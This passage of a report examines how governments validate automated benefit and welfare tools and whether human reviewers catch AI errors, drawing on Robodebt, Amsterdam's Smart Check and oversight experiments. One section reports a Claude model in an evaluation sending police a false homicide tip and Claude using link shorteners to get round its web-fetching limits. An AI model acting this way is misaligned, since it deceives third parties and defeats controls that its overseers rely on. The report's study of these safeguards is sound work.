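| Dutch childcare benefits | Demanded the whole benefit back | Risk scores that used nationality and that staff could not explain |
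| Arkansas | Given everyone in a group the same hours | Ignored diabetes and miscoded cerebral palsy |
| South Africa | Counted a loan as income | Left applicants with nobody to tell that it was a loan |

Australia came close to testing this in 2015, when the department ran a manual version of Robodebt. Staff did the work but still used the tax office figures to raise a debt when someone did not respond. They would have sent the same false debt to the woman who worked for half the year. In the Netherlands, officials and judges applied the repayment rule themselves. Removing nationality from the risk model, or building a fairer model as Amsterdam later tried to do in a welfare pilot, would have changed which parents came under suspicion but not how much they had to repay.

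The comparison assumes that staff would have followed the rule. A nurse in Arkansas who saw that someone could not get out of bed alone might have made an exception, and an official in South Africa might have accepted a letter from the person who made the loan. Staff can also use their discretion against people they distrust, as the Dutch investigators did.

The comparison also assumes that a government would have paid for all those staff. Robodebt's expected savings depended on removing staff from the process. At the old rate of 20,000 reviews a year, the department would have needed 43 years to review the first 866,857 cases. Even if every review at that rate had ended in a false debt, fewer than 90,000 people would have received one before the scheme ended in November 2019, compared with the 433,000 who did.

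## Which decisions should a system be allowed to make?

Robodebt used an employer's yearly pay total as evidence of what a person had earned in a particular fortnight. The total was a good reason to review the person's file, but it did not show fortnightly earnings. Because the same output can be good enough for one use and useless for another, validation has to specify what the deployer may do with the output, for which people and under what conditions, as well as whether the software is approved.

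Caetano and colleagues advise organisations to ask whether to use AI for a task before asking how. They also warn that organisations tend to underestimate risks when an assessment leaves room for discretion. The assessor should therefore be someone who does not gain from the launch.

### The Validity Case

Mukundan and colleagues propose the Validity Case, a set of seven questions about each claim a deployer wants to rely on. Suppose a council pays emergency rent grants of £600 to households whose income last month was below £1,500. A developer offers it a tool that reads bank statements and labels each applicant "eligible" or "high risk". The council wants the tool to approve and refuse applications automatically.

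*What claim will support the decision?* The label "high risk" could mean that the household earns too much, that documents are missing or that the applicant is lying. The council drops the label, because bank statements don't measure honesty, and uses the claim "income last month was £1,500 or more" instead.

*Do the observations support that meaning?* The developer trained the tool on caseworkers' past decisions. Those included 2,000 refusals, 600 of them for missing documents, so the tool has partly learned to recognise people who are likely to leave out documents. The developer removes those 600 cases and retrains the tool.

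The tool can misjudge a household's income because a deposit may be a loan or a transfer from the household's own savings. The assessor tests the tool on 500 past files in which caseworkers had confirmed the income. It is right about 392 of the 400 households it places below the limit (98%) but only 75 of the 100 it places above the limit (75%), a difference that its overall accuracy of 93% doesn't show.

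The evidence may not apply to self-employed people, who now make up a fifth of applicants but account for only 11 of the 500 files. Even if the tool was right about all 11, its true error rate for the self-employed could be above 20%.

A mistaken approval costs the council £600, but a family could lose its home because of a mistaken refusal. The test results justify using the tool to approve employees it places below the limit, but not to refuse anyone, because one refusal in four would be wrong. When the tool finds too much money in an account, a caseworker can phone to ask where it came from. The call is reasonable even if the money turns out not to be income, in which case a refusal would be wrong.

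*Who must answer a challenge?* The council names the assessor and the people responsible in its own housing team and at the developer. Anyone who reviews a disputed decision must be able to see the evidence, disregard the system's output and correct the result.

The council will test the tool again, and reconsider how much to rely on it, if the developer updates it, the income limit changes or a bank redesigns its statements. The council also names a manager who can switch the tool off.

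The assessor can then reach one of four findings about each claim.

| Finding | What the deployer must do | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | Reformulate or withdraw it | "High risk" as a judgment of honesty |
| The claim has a clear meaning but too little evidence | Get more evidence, narrow the use or wait | Automatic refusals, and any decision about self-employed people |
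| The evidence supports a limited use | Allow only that use and monitor it | Approving employees below the income limit |
| The evidence contradicts the claim, or an assumption fails | Suspend the use and reconsider past decisions | The tool starts to misread one bank's new statements |

The council ends up with a much narrower tool than it wanted. If 800 of each month's 1,000 applicants are employees and the tool places 640 of them below the limit, it approves those 640. About 13 of these approvals will be mistaken, costing £7,800 in total. Caseworkers decide the other 360 cases without seeing a label.

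Those 360 households, which include every self-employed applicant, may have to wait longer. A grant that arrives after an eviction is not much better than a refusal, so the council should use the staff time it saves to handle these cases and compare waiting times between groups. It should also make the software unable to issue a refusal. Mukundan and colleagues warn that a restriction recorded only in technical documents may have little effect on how people use the output.

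There is no universal accuracy threshold, because the evidence a deployer needs depends on how serious the errors are and whether anyone can reverse them. Where possible, the assessor should set the standard before the test, so that nobody can lower it after seeing the results. Completing a Validity Case is not enough, because an unchecked false answer could mislead the people relying on it, just as the Robodebt proposal misled Cabinet about how the department would assess income.

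### What each kind of trial leaves unproved

The council's test used past files, which are the cheapest evidence. Other kinds cost more and answer different questions.

| Evidence | How it works | What it can show | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past data | The tool runs on old cases with known outcomes | How well it matches the records | Its accuracy for new applicants and for people whose outcomes nobody recorded |
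| Silent trial | The tool runs on new cases, but nobody uses its outputs | How well it handles current cases | How staff and applicants will respond to it |
| Staged rollout | The tool affects a few real cases, then more if the results are good | Workload, complaints and errors in real use | Whether the tool caused the changes, and how often rare faults occur |
| Randomised trial | Chance determines which cases the tool is used for | Its average effect on the outcome measured | Its effect on other outcomes or in other places |

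The results of a silent trial are only as reliable as the answers the deployer compares the tool's outputs with. If staff investigate only the cases the tool flags, they will find people it wrongly flagged but not those it wrongly passed. They also need to investigate a random sample of the cases it didn't flag.

Small rollouts can miss serious faults. If a tool makes no serious errors in its first 300 cases, its true rate of serious errors could still be about 1%. At 100,000 decisions a year, that would mean serious errors for about 1,000 people.

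Randomised trials provide the strongest evidence that using a tool changes an outcome, but researchers have to choose the right outcome. Mukundan and colleagues describe a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Students with access to a standard GPT-4 chatbot did better than the control group in practice sessions, but worse once the chatbot was taken away. Practice scores alone would have made the chatbot look successful. A version with tutoring safeguards largely avoided the worse performance after removal.

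A successful trial also tests the tool together with the people who used it, so if doctors caught the software's mistakes, the result does not show that the software would be safe without them. For benefits, ethics also limits what a trial can do. A council could fairly choose at random whose application staff read first, but it would struggle to justify choosing at random who faces refusal by an untested tool.

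### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a welfare tool more carefully than most governments do, and then dropped it. The tool, Smart Check, scored welfare applications to decide which ones investigators should examine. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants at home, and city figures show that more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

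The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and previous benefits, and left out nationality, gender and age. It learned from 3,400 past investigations. In a test much like a silent trial, the city then ran it on applications from 2021 and 2022, and investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that in this test the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

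The city also tested its caseworkers, which deployers rarely do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. They did the reverse among applications that had not deserved it. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between parents and other applicants grew, and the city had not checked for it.

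In 2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than other applicants. With so few applications, chance may explain part of these differences.

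One likely reason for the extra flags is that more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose a model flags 80% of applications with serious errors and 20% of the others. If half of all applications have serious errors, 80% of its flags will be right. If only 7% do, 23% of the same model's flags will be right. Lighthouse Reports suggests that a higher cut-off could have fixed this problem but considers the reversed bias harder to explain.

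In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The city had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that going back to caseworkers was also a decision, because the city knew they were biased too. But Smart Check flagged more people without finding errors more reliably, so it offered no benefit to justify its own bias. The project manager wanted another 12 months of testing. During that time, the city could have run the model on new applications without using the results to investigate anyone. It would have been wise to test the corrected model the same way before the pilot.

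Some critics thought the city was automating the wrong decision. A council that represents benefit recipients called the plan disproportionate in 2022 because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. Such a model might be just as inaccurate, but its mistakes would lead to unnecessary letters rather than home visits.

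The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry on Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists the tool as out of use. Its stated advantages are still that the model selects applications better than staff and treats most groups more equally, but the pilot contradicted both.

### Right once or right every time

Accuracy figures usually come from running each test case once. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a deployer also needs to know how often it answers a case correctly on every run. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions came in groups of four close variants.

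The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their estimated chance of being right on all 16 tries, four for each variant in a group, averaged 85.8%. The lowest score among 12 models, including smaller, faster ones, was 18.6%, although that model could almost always get at least one of the 16 right.

One wrong answer can matter a lot. Suppose a model answers the same question six times and is right five times. Its single-try accuracy is 83%. But if four of the six answers are picked at random, the chance that all four are right is 33%, because only five of the 15 possible sets of four leave out the wrong answer.

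If a model with 97% accuracy made its mistakes at random, it would answer a question correctly on all 16 tries only 61% of the time. The best models did much better than that, so their errors were concentrated in certain questions. Repeating a question can therefore reveal answers that vary, but not mistakes that a model makes every time.

These results are not a general error rate, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers involved interpreting images. Individual volunteers also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions correctly.

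The council could use the same method on its rent tool. It would run each test file several times, then run it again after changing details that should not matter, such as the surname or the order of the pages. If a household gets a grant on one run and not on the next, the council cannot give the household a good reason for either result. The council could let the tool approve an application only if every run gives that result.

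### Passing uncertain cases to a person

*Deferral* means passing a case to a person instead of deciding it automatically. The usual method is to set a confidence threshold. Suppose another benefits tool assesses 1,000 applications and estimates how likely each answer is to be right. The figures in the table hold if these estimates are accurate and caseworkers make mistakes in 10% of the cases they receive.

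| The tool decides when it is at least | Cases passed on | Tool's errors | Tool's error rate | Errors including caseworkers' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% confident (every case) | 0 | 115 | 11.5% | 115 |
| 70% confident | 100 (10%) | 75 | 8.3% | 85 |
| 85% confident | 300 (30%) | 30 | 4.3% | 60 |
| 95% confident | 500 (50%) | 10 | 2.0% | 60 |

Raising the threshold from 85% to 95% more than halves the tool's error rate but does not reduce the total number of errors, because the tool and the caseworkers each get 10% of the extra 200 cases wrong.

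To choose a threshold, let p be the chance that the tool is right, H the harm of a wrong decision, r the cost of a review and e the reviewer's error rate. Passing a case on is worthwhile when (1 − p)H is greater than r + eH, which means when

p < 1 − e − r/H

If a wrong decision does £600 of harm, a review costs £30 and reviewers are wrong 10% of the time, the deployer should send a case to a reviewer whenever the system is less than 85% likely to be right. The reviewers' actual error rate may be higher, since they usually get the difficult cases.

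Deferral works only when the model is uncertain, so it misses confident answers to the wrong question. If a loan pushes a family's deposits over the limit, the rent tool may be 99% sure that the deposits exceed the limit, and it will be right. A confidence threshold would not send that case to a caseworker. Robodebt had no uncertainty to measure, because its software divided each total exactly. A deployer therefore also needs to send some kinds of case, such as all refusals, to a person regardless of confidence, and to check a random sample of the confident decisions.

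### Reviewing rules instead of cases

A study of donated kidneys, published in October 2026, combined deferral with a check on the confident decisions. Nearly 30% of the kidneys that US surgeons recover from deceased donors never reach a patient. The organisations that allocate kidneys offer each one to patients in a fixed order, and it deteriorates until someone accepts it. These organisations can depart from the order to place a kidney faster, but this is unfair to the patients they pass over.

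In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) trained models to estimate the chance that one of the first 100 offers of a kidney would succeed. They treated losing a kidney as twice as bad as skipping the order unnecessarily, so their system recommends skipping it when that chance is below two-thirds. Two simple models learned rules from past cases, each with a range for the true acceptance rate. A model recommends an action only if the whole range lies on one side of two-thirds. The system defers if neither model recommends an action or if they recommend opposite actions.

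On 21,574 test kidneys, the system deferred 6.5% of cases and disagreed with the recorded outcome in about 19% of those it decided. If it had acted only when both models recommended the same action, it would have deferred 20.6% of cases and been wrong in about 15% of the rest.

When only one model was certain, the recommendations matched the outcome 57% or 61% of the time, depending on the model. This certainty applied to groups of kidneys rather than to each kidney. For example, one rule covers kidneys with an acceptance rate between 50% and 66%. Because that rate is below two-thirds, the system recommends skipping the order for all of them, although at least half would probably have gone to a patient quickly anyway. This may still be reasonable given the value placed on saving kidneys.

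The system's decisions came from 113 rules, which reviewers could check without opening 21,574 files. The researchers had an AI agent compare each rule with 20 medical papers and guidelines. The agent recommended keeping 62 rules (decide), deferring to doctors on 43 (defer) and considering the opposite action for eight (deviate). Under these recommendations, doctors would review 32.4% of the kidneys for which only one model had been certain and 10.0% of those for which both had been certain.

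All eight reversals would keep kidneys in the normal order. Six involved signs of sudden kidney injury in the donor, which surgeons have often treated as a reason to refuse. Recent studies suggest that such kidneys can work well. The rules predicted what surgeons had done, so no measure of confidence would have shown that the surgeons might be mistaken. But reversing a rule helps only if surgeons also start accepting these kidneys, because returning them to the normal order could waste more of them if surgeons keep refusing.

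The audit was exploratory. The AI agent chose the papers and devised the criteria itself, the researchers encouraged it to be permissive, and no clinicians validated its recommendations. A more complex model stood in for the people who would decide deferred cases. The study shows that reviewing rules can save a lot of work, but not that this review reached the right conclusions. The method also requires rules that people can read, which a large language model does not provide.

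### When software acts on its own decisions

An AI *agent* can carry out a decision as well as make it, for example by sending a payment or changing a record. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on agents that run computer networks and cloud services. It proposes that each level of freedom given to an agent have its own permitted tools, independent checks, spending or usage limits, and plan for undoing changes. For example, an agent might diagnose why a website is slow and propose reversing a recent update. Separate software would check the proposal, apply it to a small part of the system, and undo the change if things got worse.

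The evidence is fairly strong for agents that look things up and diagnose faults, but much less complete for agents that make changes. Trials in computer networks can't show how such controls would work in a benefits office, but the council could apply the same kinds of limit to its rent grants.

| Action | Limit enforced outside the model | If something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read an application | Access only to files in its queue | Staff can see from the log what it opened |
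| Pay a grant | £600 per household and £25,000 a day | Staff can cancel within 24 hours |
| Change an applicant's bank details | No access | A caseworker makes any change |
| Refuse an application | No such command | A caseworker decides |

These limits should be in ordinary code that checks every action, because a model may misread or work around an instruction in its prompt. If the payment software rejects anything above £600, it will block a £6,000 payment however persuasive the agent's reasons are.

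The 24-hour delay lets the council cancel a payment before the money leaves its account. Reclaiming the money later would also reverse the payment, but it would leave a poor household with a debt, as Robodebt did. The council should therefore bear the cost of mistakes it notices too late to cancel. It cannot undo some actions at all, such as sending a letter that frightens someone into moving out.

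An incident at Anthropic shows what can happen when the limits are incomplete. In July 2026 the company had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and used the police tip form to claim that it recalled seeing someone nearby who matched the description, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

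A list of prohibited actions covers only what its writers think of. A safer design blocks everything except a short list of permitted actions. In this test, that list could have let the model read pages but not send anything. Even technical limits can have gaps. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes cases in which Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. The company judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

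The false tip did little damage because the police system marked it as spam and nobody passed it on to investigators. Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

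The time it takes to notice a fault matters as much as the limit on each action. Even with the daily cap, if every payment the council's agent made were wrong, the loss could reach £50,000 if staff took two days to notice and about £2 million if they took 81.

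## Can human reviewers catch the errors?

Passing a case to a person protects the applicant only if that person decides it correctly. In the rent-grant example, caseworkers decide the difficult cases without seeing any label from the software. Many deployers instead have the software recommend a decision in every case and a member of staff check it before it takes effect. These reviewers have to notice and correct wrong recommendations without changing the right ones. Experiments show that they often miss errors they would probably not have made by themselves.

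### What a reviewer needs

| What the reviewer needs | How it goes missing | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The screen shows only the score and its stated reasons | The recruiter never sees the letter that explains the career break |
| Skill | Software takes over the routine cases on which staff used to learn | A new recruiter has never assessed an application without a score |
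| Time | The deployer sets caseloads by how fast people can approve outputs | 200 applications in a seven-hour day leave about two minutes for each |
| Authority | Staff can't change the output, or need a manager's permission | The recruiter can drop people from the shortlist but not add them |
| A reason to disagree | Approval takes one click, but overruling takes a written justification | Nobody hears about the good applicants whom the firm turned away |

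A human check can be useless if the reviewer lacks just one necessary thing, such as authority or information. Nurses in Arkansas had the skill to see that the software had set the wrong hours of care, but they had no authority to change them. Dutch officials could reject a claim's risk score but did not know what had produced it.

A skilled reviewer with plenty of time still has to know which check would expose the fault. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes had hidden faults. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the hidden faults. Some ran only general checks, and others found evidence of the fault but misread it. Similarly, a caseworker can check that the software added up a family's deposits correctly without checking whether the deposits were income.

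Reviewers also lose interest when their work seems to change nothing. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students. The tutors knew the subject and had to comment on only five conversations a week, but they found the task repetitive and could not tell whether their comments made any difference. A filter that let them choose which conversations to review made the work more stimulating but did not remove that doubt. The lecturer updated the assistant only once using their feedback.

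### Automation bias and its opposite

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Green (2022) describes two forms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. People may fail to act because the software raised no alarm, or they may follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong.

Wrong suggestions can make human reviewers much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

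People also reject good advice, which researchers call *algorithm aversion*. Green cites evidence that US judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Training that only encourages scepticism could therefore replace one kind of error with another.

### Green's argument

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that all three approaches assume people can reliably tell when an algorithm is wrong, and that the evidence contradicts this.

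An agency can avoid the restrictions on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Giving reviewers discretion does not help if they use it badly. For example, London police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. The documents that call for "meaningful" involvement do not define it precisely, but they suggest that reviewers should be able to overrule the system, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information for themselves. Green argues that these conditions either fail to improve decisions or are very hard to meet.

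He also thinks that weak review does harm of its own. It makes a faulty system look safe, so an agency that should have abandoned the system can keep it by adding a reviewer. When something goes wrong, the agency and the developer can blame that reviewer.

Green therefore proposes *institutional oversight*. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify in writing why the algorithm is suitable for the decision, and provide evidence that any human review the agency relies on works. The public would then examine the justification and have to approve the algorithm before the agency could use it. Agencies could still use human review, but not to excuse a system that violates rights or is untrustworthy.

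One reply is that some reviewers do catch errors. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's mistakes. Another reply is that review fails because organisations design it badly. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) recommend assigning review to trained people with the power to intervene, and dividing it into layers. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct a single report, developers might watch for a decline in performance across thousands of reports, and a compliance officer might order changes to the model.

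Layers would help with faults that nobody can see in a single file. But Gaube and colleagues offer a framework without testing whether it catches more errors, so Green's demand for evidence still applies to it. The public vote that Green proposes before launch also has limits, since it cannot reveal that the software will misread a bank statement a year later. Slow approval could also prolong a manual process that produces even more mistakes.

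### How many errors do reviewers catch?

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people recruited online. The 3,957 questions included whether a statement was true, whether an AI agent's plan was safe and whether a model was being deceptive. At least three people answered each question, and the researchers used the most common answer.

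Without help, people correctly answered 36.7% of the questions that Anthropic's Sonnet model got wrong. When they chose from three candidate answers that Sonnet had written, each with a short justification, they correctly answered only 20.6% of those questions. In a second method, Google's Gemini split each question into parts and usually filled in the answers for people to check. Of the questions that Gemini got wrong, people answered 36.2% correctly without this help and 21.8% with it.

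Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people who had help also did better on questions that the models got right. It was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's help and 64.5% with Gemini's. A deployer that tracked only overall accuracy would not have noticed that its reviewers were catching fewer errors. The researchers do not treat these comparisons as a controlled experiment, so the results do not prove that the help caused the drop in errors caught.

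If software makes 10,000 decisions and 500 are wrong, reviewers who catch 36.7% of the errors miss about 316, and reviewers who catch 20.6% miss 397. At the lower rate, about 80 more people receive a wrong decision that a human reviewer has approved.

Reviewers can also turn right decisions into wrong ones. People without help were wrong on about 24% of the questions that Sonnet got right. At that rate, they would spoil about 2,250 of the 9,500 correct decisions. Real reviewers should do far less damage, because the researchers chose questions that both people and models find hard. But even a low rate matters. Let e be the system's error rate, c the share of errors that reviewers catch and s the share of correct decisions that they spoil. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

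s < c × e/(1 − e)

If a system gets 5% of its decisions wrong and reviewers catch 36.7% of those errors, review reduces the total number of errors only if reviewers wrongly change fewer than 1.9% of the correct decisions. If the system's error rate is 1%, the limit falls to 0.4%. This calculation counts all errors equally, so a deployer might accept more errors from reviewers if those were mistaken approvals and the errors caught were mistaken refusals.

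### When the system breaks down

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers do better when a system fails badly. The 48 participants, 18 final-year medical students and 30 doctors, each classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI system had been 96% accurate in tests, but its advice was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

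The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten recordings to 58% in the last ten, although the accuracy of unaided judgments did not decline. Anyone who realised the advice was now always wrong could have scored 100% by choosing the opposite. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did so when asked directly about changes. Their confidence in their own judgment had fallen faster than their trust in the system.

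In the last ten cases, the sound and the picture on the screen also came from different recordings. The mismatch was meant as an extra warning, but it makes it harder to tell how much of the final drop came from the bad advice.

### Errors against the person

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, found that teachers were more likely to defer to software when its mistake hurt the student. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise that had received 5 out of 10 but deserved either 8 or 2. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so the right mark was easy to work out. The researchers randomly told teachers that either a colleague or an AI system had given the mark.

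When the original mark was too low, teachers' corrected marks were on average 1.39 points away from the right one if they thought a colleague had given the original, and 1.59 if they thought software had. Using a regression, the researchers estimated the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%, which is larger than the 14% difference between the plain averages. When the original mark was too high, it made no measurable difference whether teachers thought it came from a colleague or from software.

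If benefits staff behave the same way, they will be worst at correcting software when it is too strict, and those errors leave people without money. But the teachers also left large errors in place when they believed a colleague had made them. Part of the problem is that people stay close to the first number they see.

### Discriminatory advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) reports a European Commission experiment with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. One group had no help, a second had advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group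 that relying on the system could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic system, which was discriminatory, as the fair one. Those who worked without either system favoured women and Germans. The fair system removed the bias against men but not the bias by nationality, and professionals using the generic system discriminated against women and Italians. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

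Even when the system graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, not automation bias. But the advice still influenced the professionals enough to change which gender was disadvantaged.

The "applicants" were volunteers who had done sums or played a game with money, and the professionals earned only a few euros. In interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants said they represented their employer's view and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. A real employer's wishes could therefore matter more than they did in the experiment.

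### Why workplace rates may differ

Errors are much more common in these experiments than in most working systems. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong. A reviewer has less reason to keep looking when only one case in 200 contains an error, and months of good results may build more trust than correct suggestions on ten mammograms. Tiredness and competing tasks would make this worse.

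Other differences between the studies and the workplace favour real reviewers. A doctor can examine the patient and a caseworker can phone the applicant, but the people who classified heart sounds had only recordings and a few basic facts. Many participants were not experts in the task; Shi and colleagues, for example, recruited paid online workers rather than trained officials. Real reviewers may also take more care because their mistakes can harm someone.

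We therefore cannot say in general whether workplace reviewers catch more or fewer errors than reviewers in the experiments. The experiments show that review can fail even under good conditions, so a deployer has to measure how well its own reviewers catch errors.

### Which remedies work?

The most popular remedy is to make reviewers judge a case before they see the output. Schlicker and colleagues had half of their participants do this, and it did not help. In the last ten recordings, the final judgments of those who judged first were 52% correct, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. Their first judgments had stayed about as accurate as before, but their accuracy fell when they revised them. A deployer could instead record the first judgment and send any disagreement with the software to a second person, though this design still needs testing.

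A related idea is to show reviewers the evidence but not the conclusion. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Jain and colleagues in which people checking facts relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its search results without its verdict. In the rent example, the caseworker would see the unusual deposits but not the software's conclusion about them.

Explanations of AI advice have had mixed results. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) describes one earlier study in which explanations made people more willing to accept AI advice but no more accurate, and another in which explanations could reduce accuracy. In the paper's own experiment, 48 people without legal expertise made parole decisions alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus a chart of the system's supposed ethnic bias, in varying order. They showed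 significantly less bias by sex and ethnicity with the charts than when they decided alone.

Most of this improvement probably came from the advice, which the researchers had balanced between groups. Adding the charts reduced bias only marginally more, though it also improved task performance. The researchers generated the bias figures at random, so the charts could not have helped anyone identify a biased system. They may have worked as a reminder to be fair, which would still be useful and easy to add.

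Confidence scores help reviewers choose where to look, but they don't flag mistakes the model is confident about. The models' stated confidence scored 73 for Sonnet and 68 for Gemini at separating right answers from wrong ones, on the 100-point ranking measure used earlier, where 50 is chance. Shi and colleagues also tried using confidence to decide whether to accept the person's answer or the model's. Across 260 combinations of task, method and model, even the best rule for each was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than always accepting the answers of whichever was better overall, the person or the model.

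Selecting able reviewers probably helps, but job titles are a poor guide to ability. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists chose the right next step in 84.0% of cases when the AI estimate was sound and 67.3% when it was wrong. Wrong estimates reduced the diagnostic accuracy of early-stage trainees but not that of advanced ones. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* warns that junior doctors may benefit most from correct alerts about collapsed lungs and suffer most from incorrect ones. But experience made no difference in the heart-sound trial. In the grading experiment, the teachers who deferred most were young, highly educated and confident with technology, and an employer might well choose such people as reviewers.

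Deployers would do better to select reviewers by how many errors they catch, which can be measured by planting known errors. Airport security similarly adds images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags. If a deployer plants 50 errors and reviewers catch 20, the catch rate is 40%, with a plausible range of about 28% to 54%. The deployer has to make the planted cases look like ordinary ones and remove them before anyone acts on them. The test also has to include correct decisions that look suspicious, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. This method measures only how well reviewers catch the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. Several of the experiments above, including the heart-sound and grading ones, used planted errors to measure reviewers, but none tested whether planting them regularly makes reviewers more careful.

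Some checks require lower caseloads, since a reviewer with two minutes per case cannot phone an applicant, but having more time does not ensure that reviewers catch errors. Participants in the heart-sound trial could replay each recording as often as they liked, and Shi and colleagues found that much longer completion times did not consistently improve accuracy. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* warns against using time as proof of real review, because a doctor can spend a long time on a bad output and still approve it, or find the fault in seconds.

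Many deployers could also monitor how often reviewers overrule the software, since the data are easy to collect, but this rate doesn't show whether reviewers overrule the right decisions. Suppose again that 500 of 10,000 decisions are wrong. A perfect reviewer would overrule those 500, while a careless one who overruled 500 at random would catch about 25 errors and reverse about 475 correct decisions. Both would have an override rate of 5%. A rate close to zero is at least a reason to investigate, because it could mean either that the system is excellent or that reviewers approve everything.

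The deployer therefore has to re-examine samples of both the decisions that reviewers changed and those they approved. Gaudeul and colleagues suggest checking overrides for bias, which would have revealed the pattern among the US judges. EU Policy Lab recommends showing reviewers data on their own performance. This would address a complaint from the professionals it interviewed, who rarely learned whether their decisions had been right. Close monitoring also has drawbacks, such as more work and defensive decisions by staff who fear that every disagreement will count against them.

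### When people improve on the machine

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that human review succeeds if the combined result is better than the software alone, or at least no worse than people alone. Their participants met neither standard consistently. When the software was 90% accurate, they scored 81%. When it was 60% accurate or less, they did better than the software but worse than people working without it.

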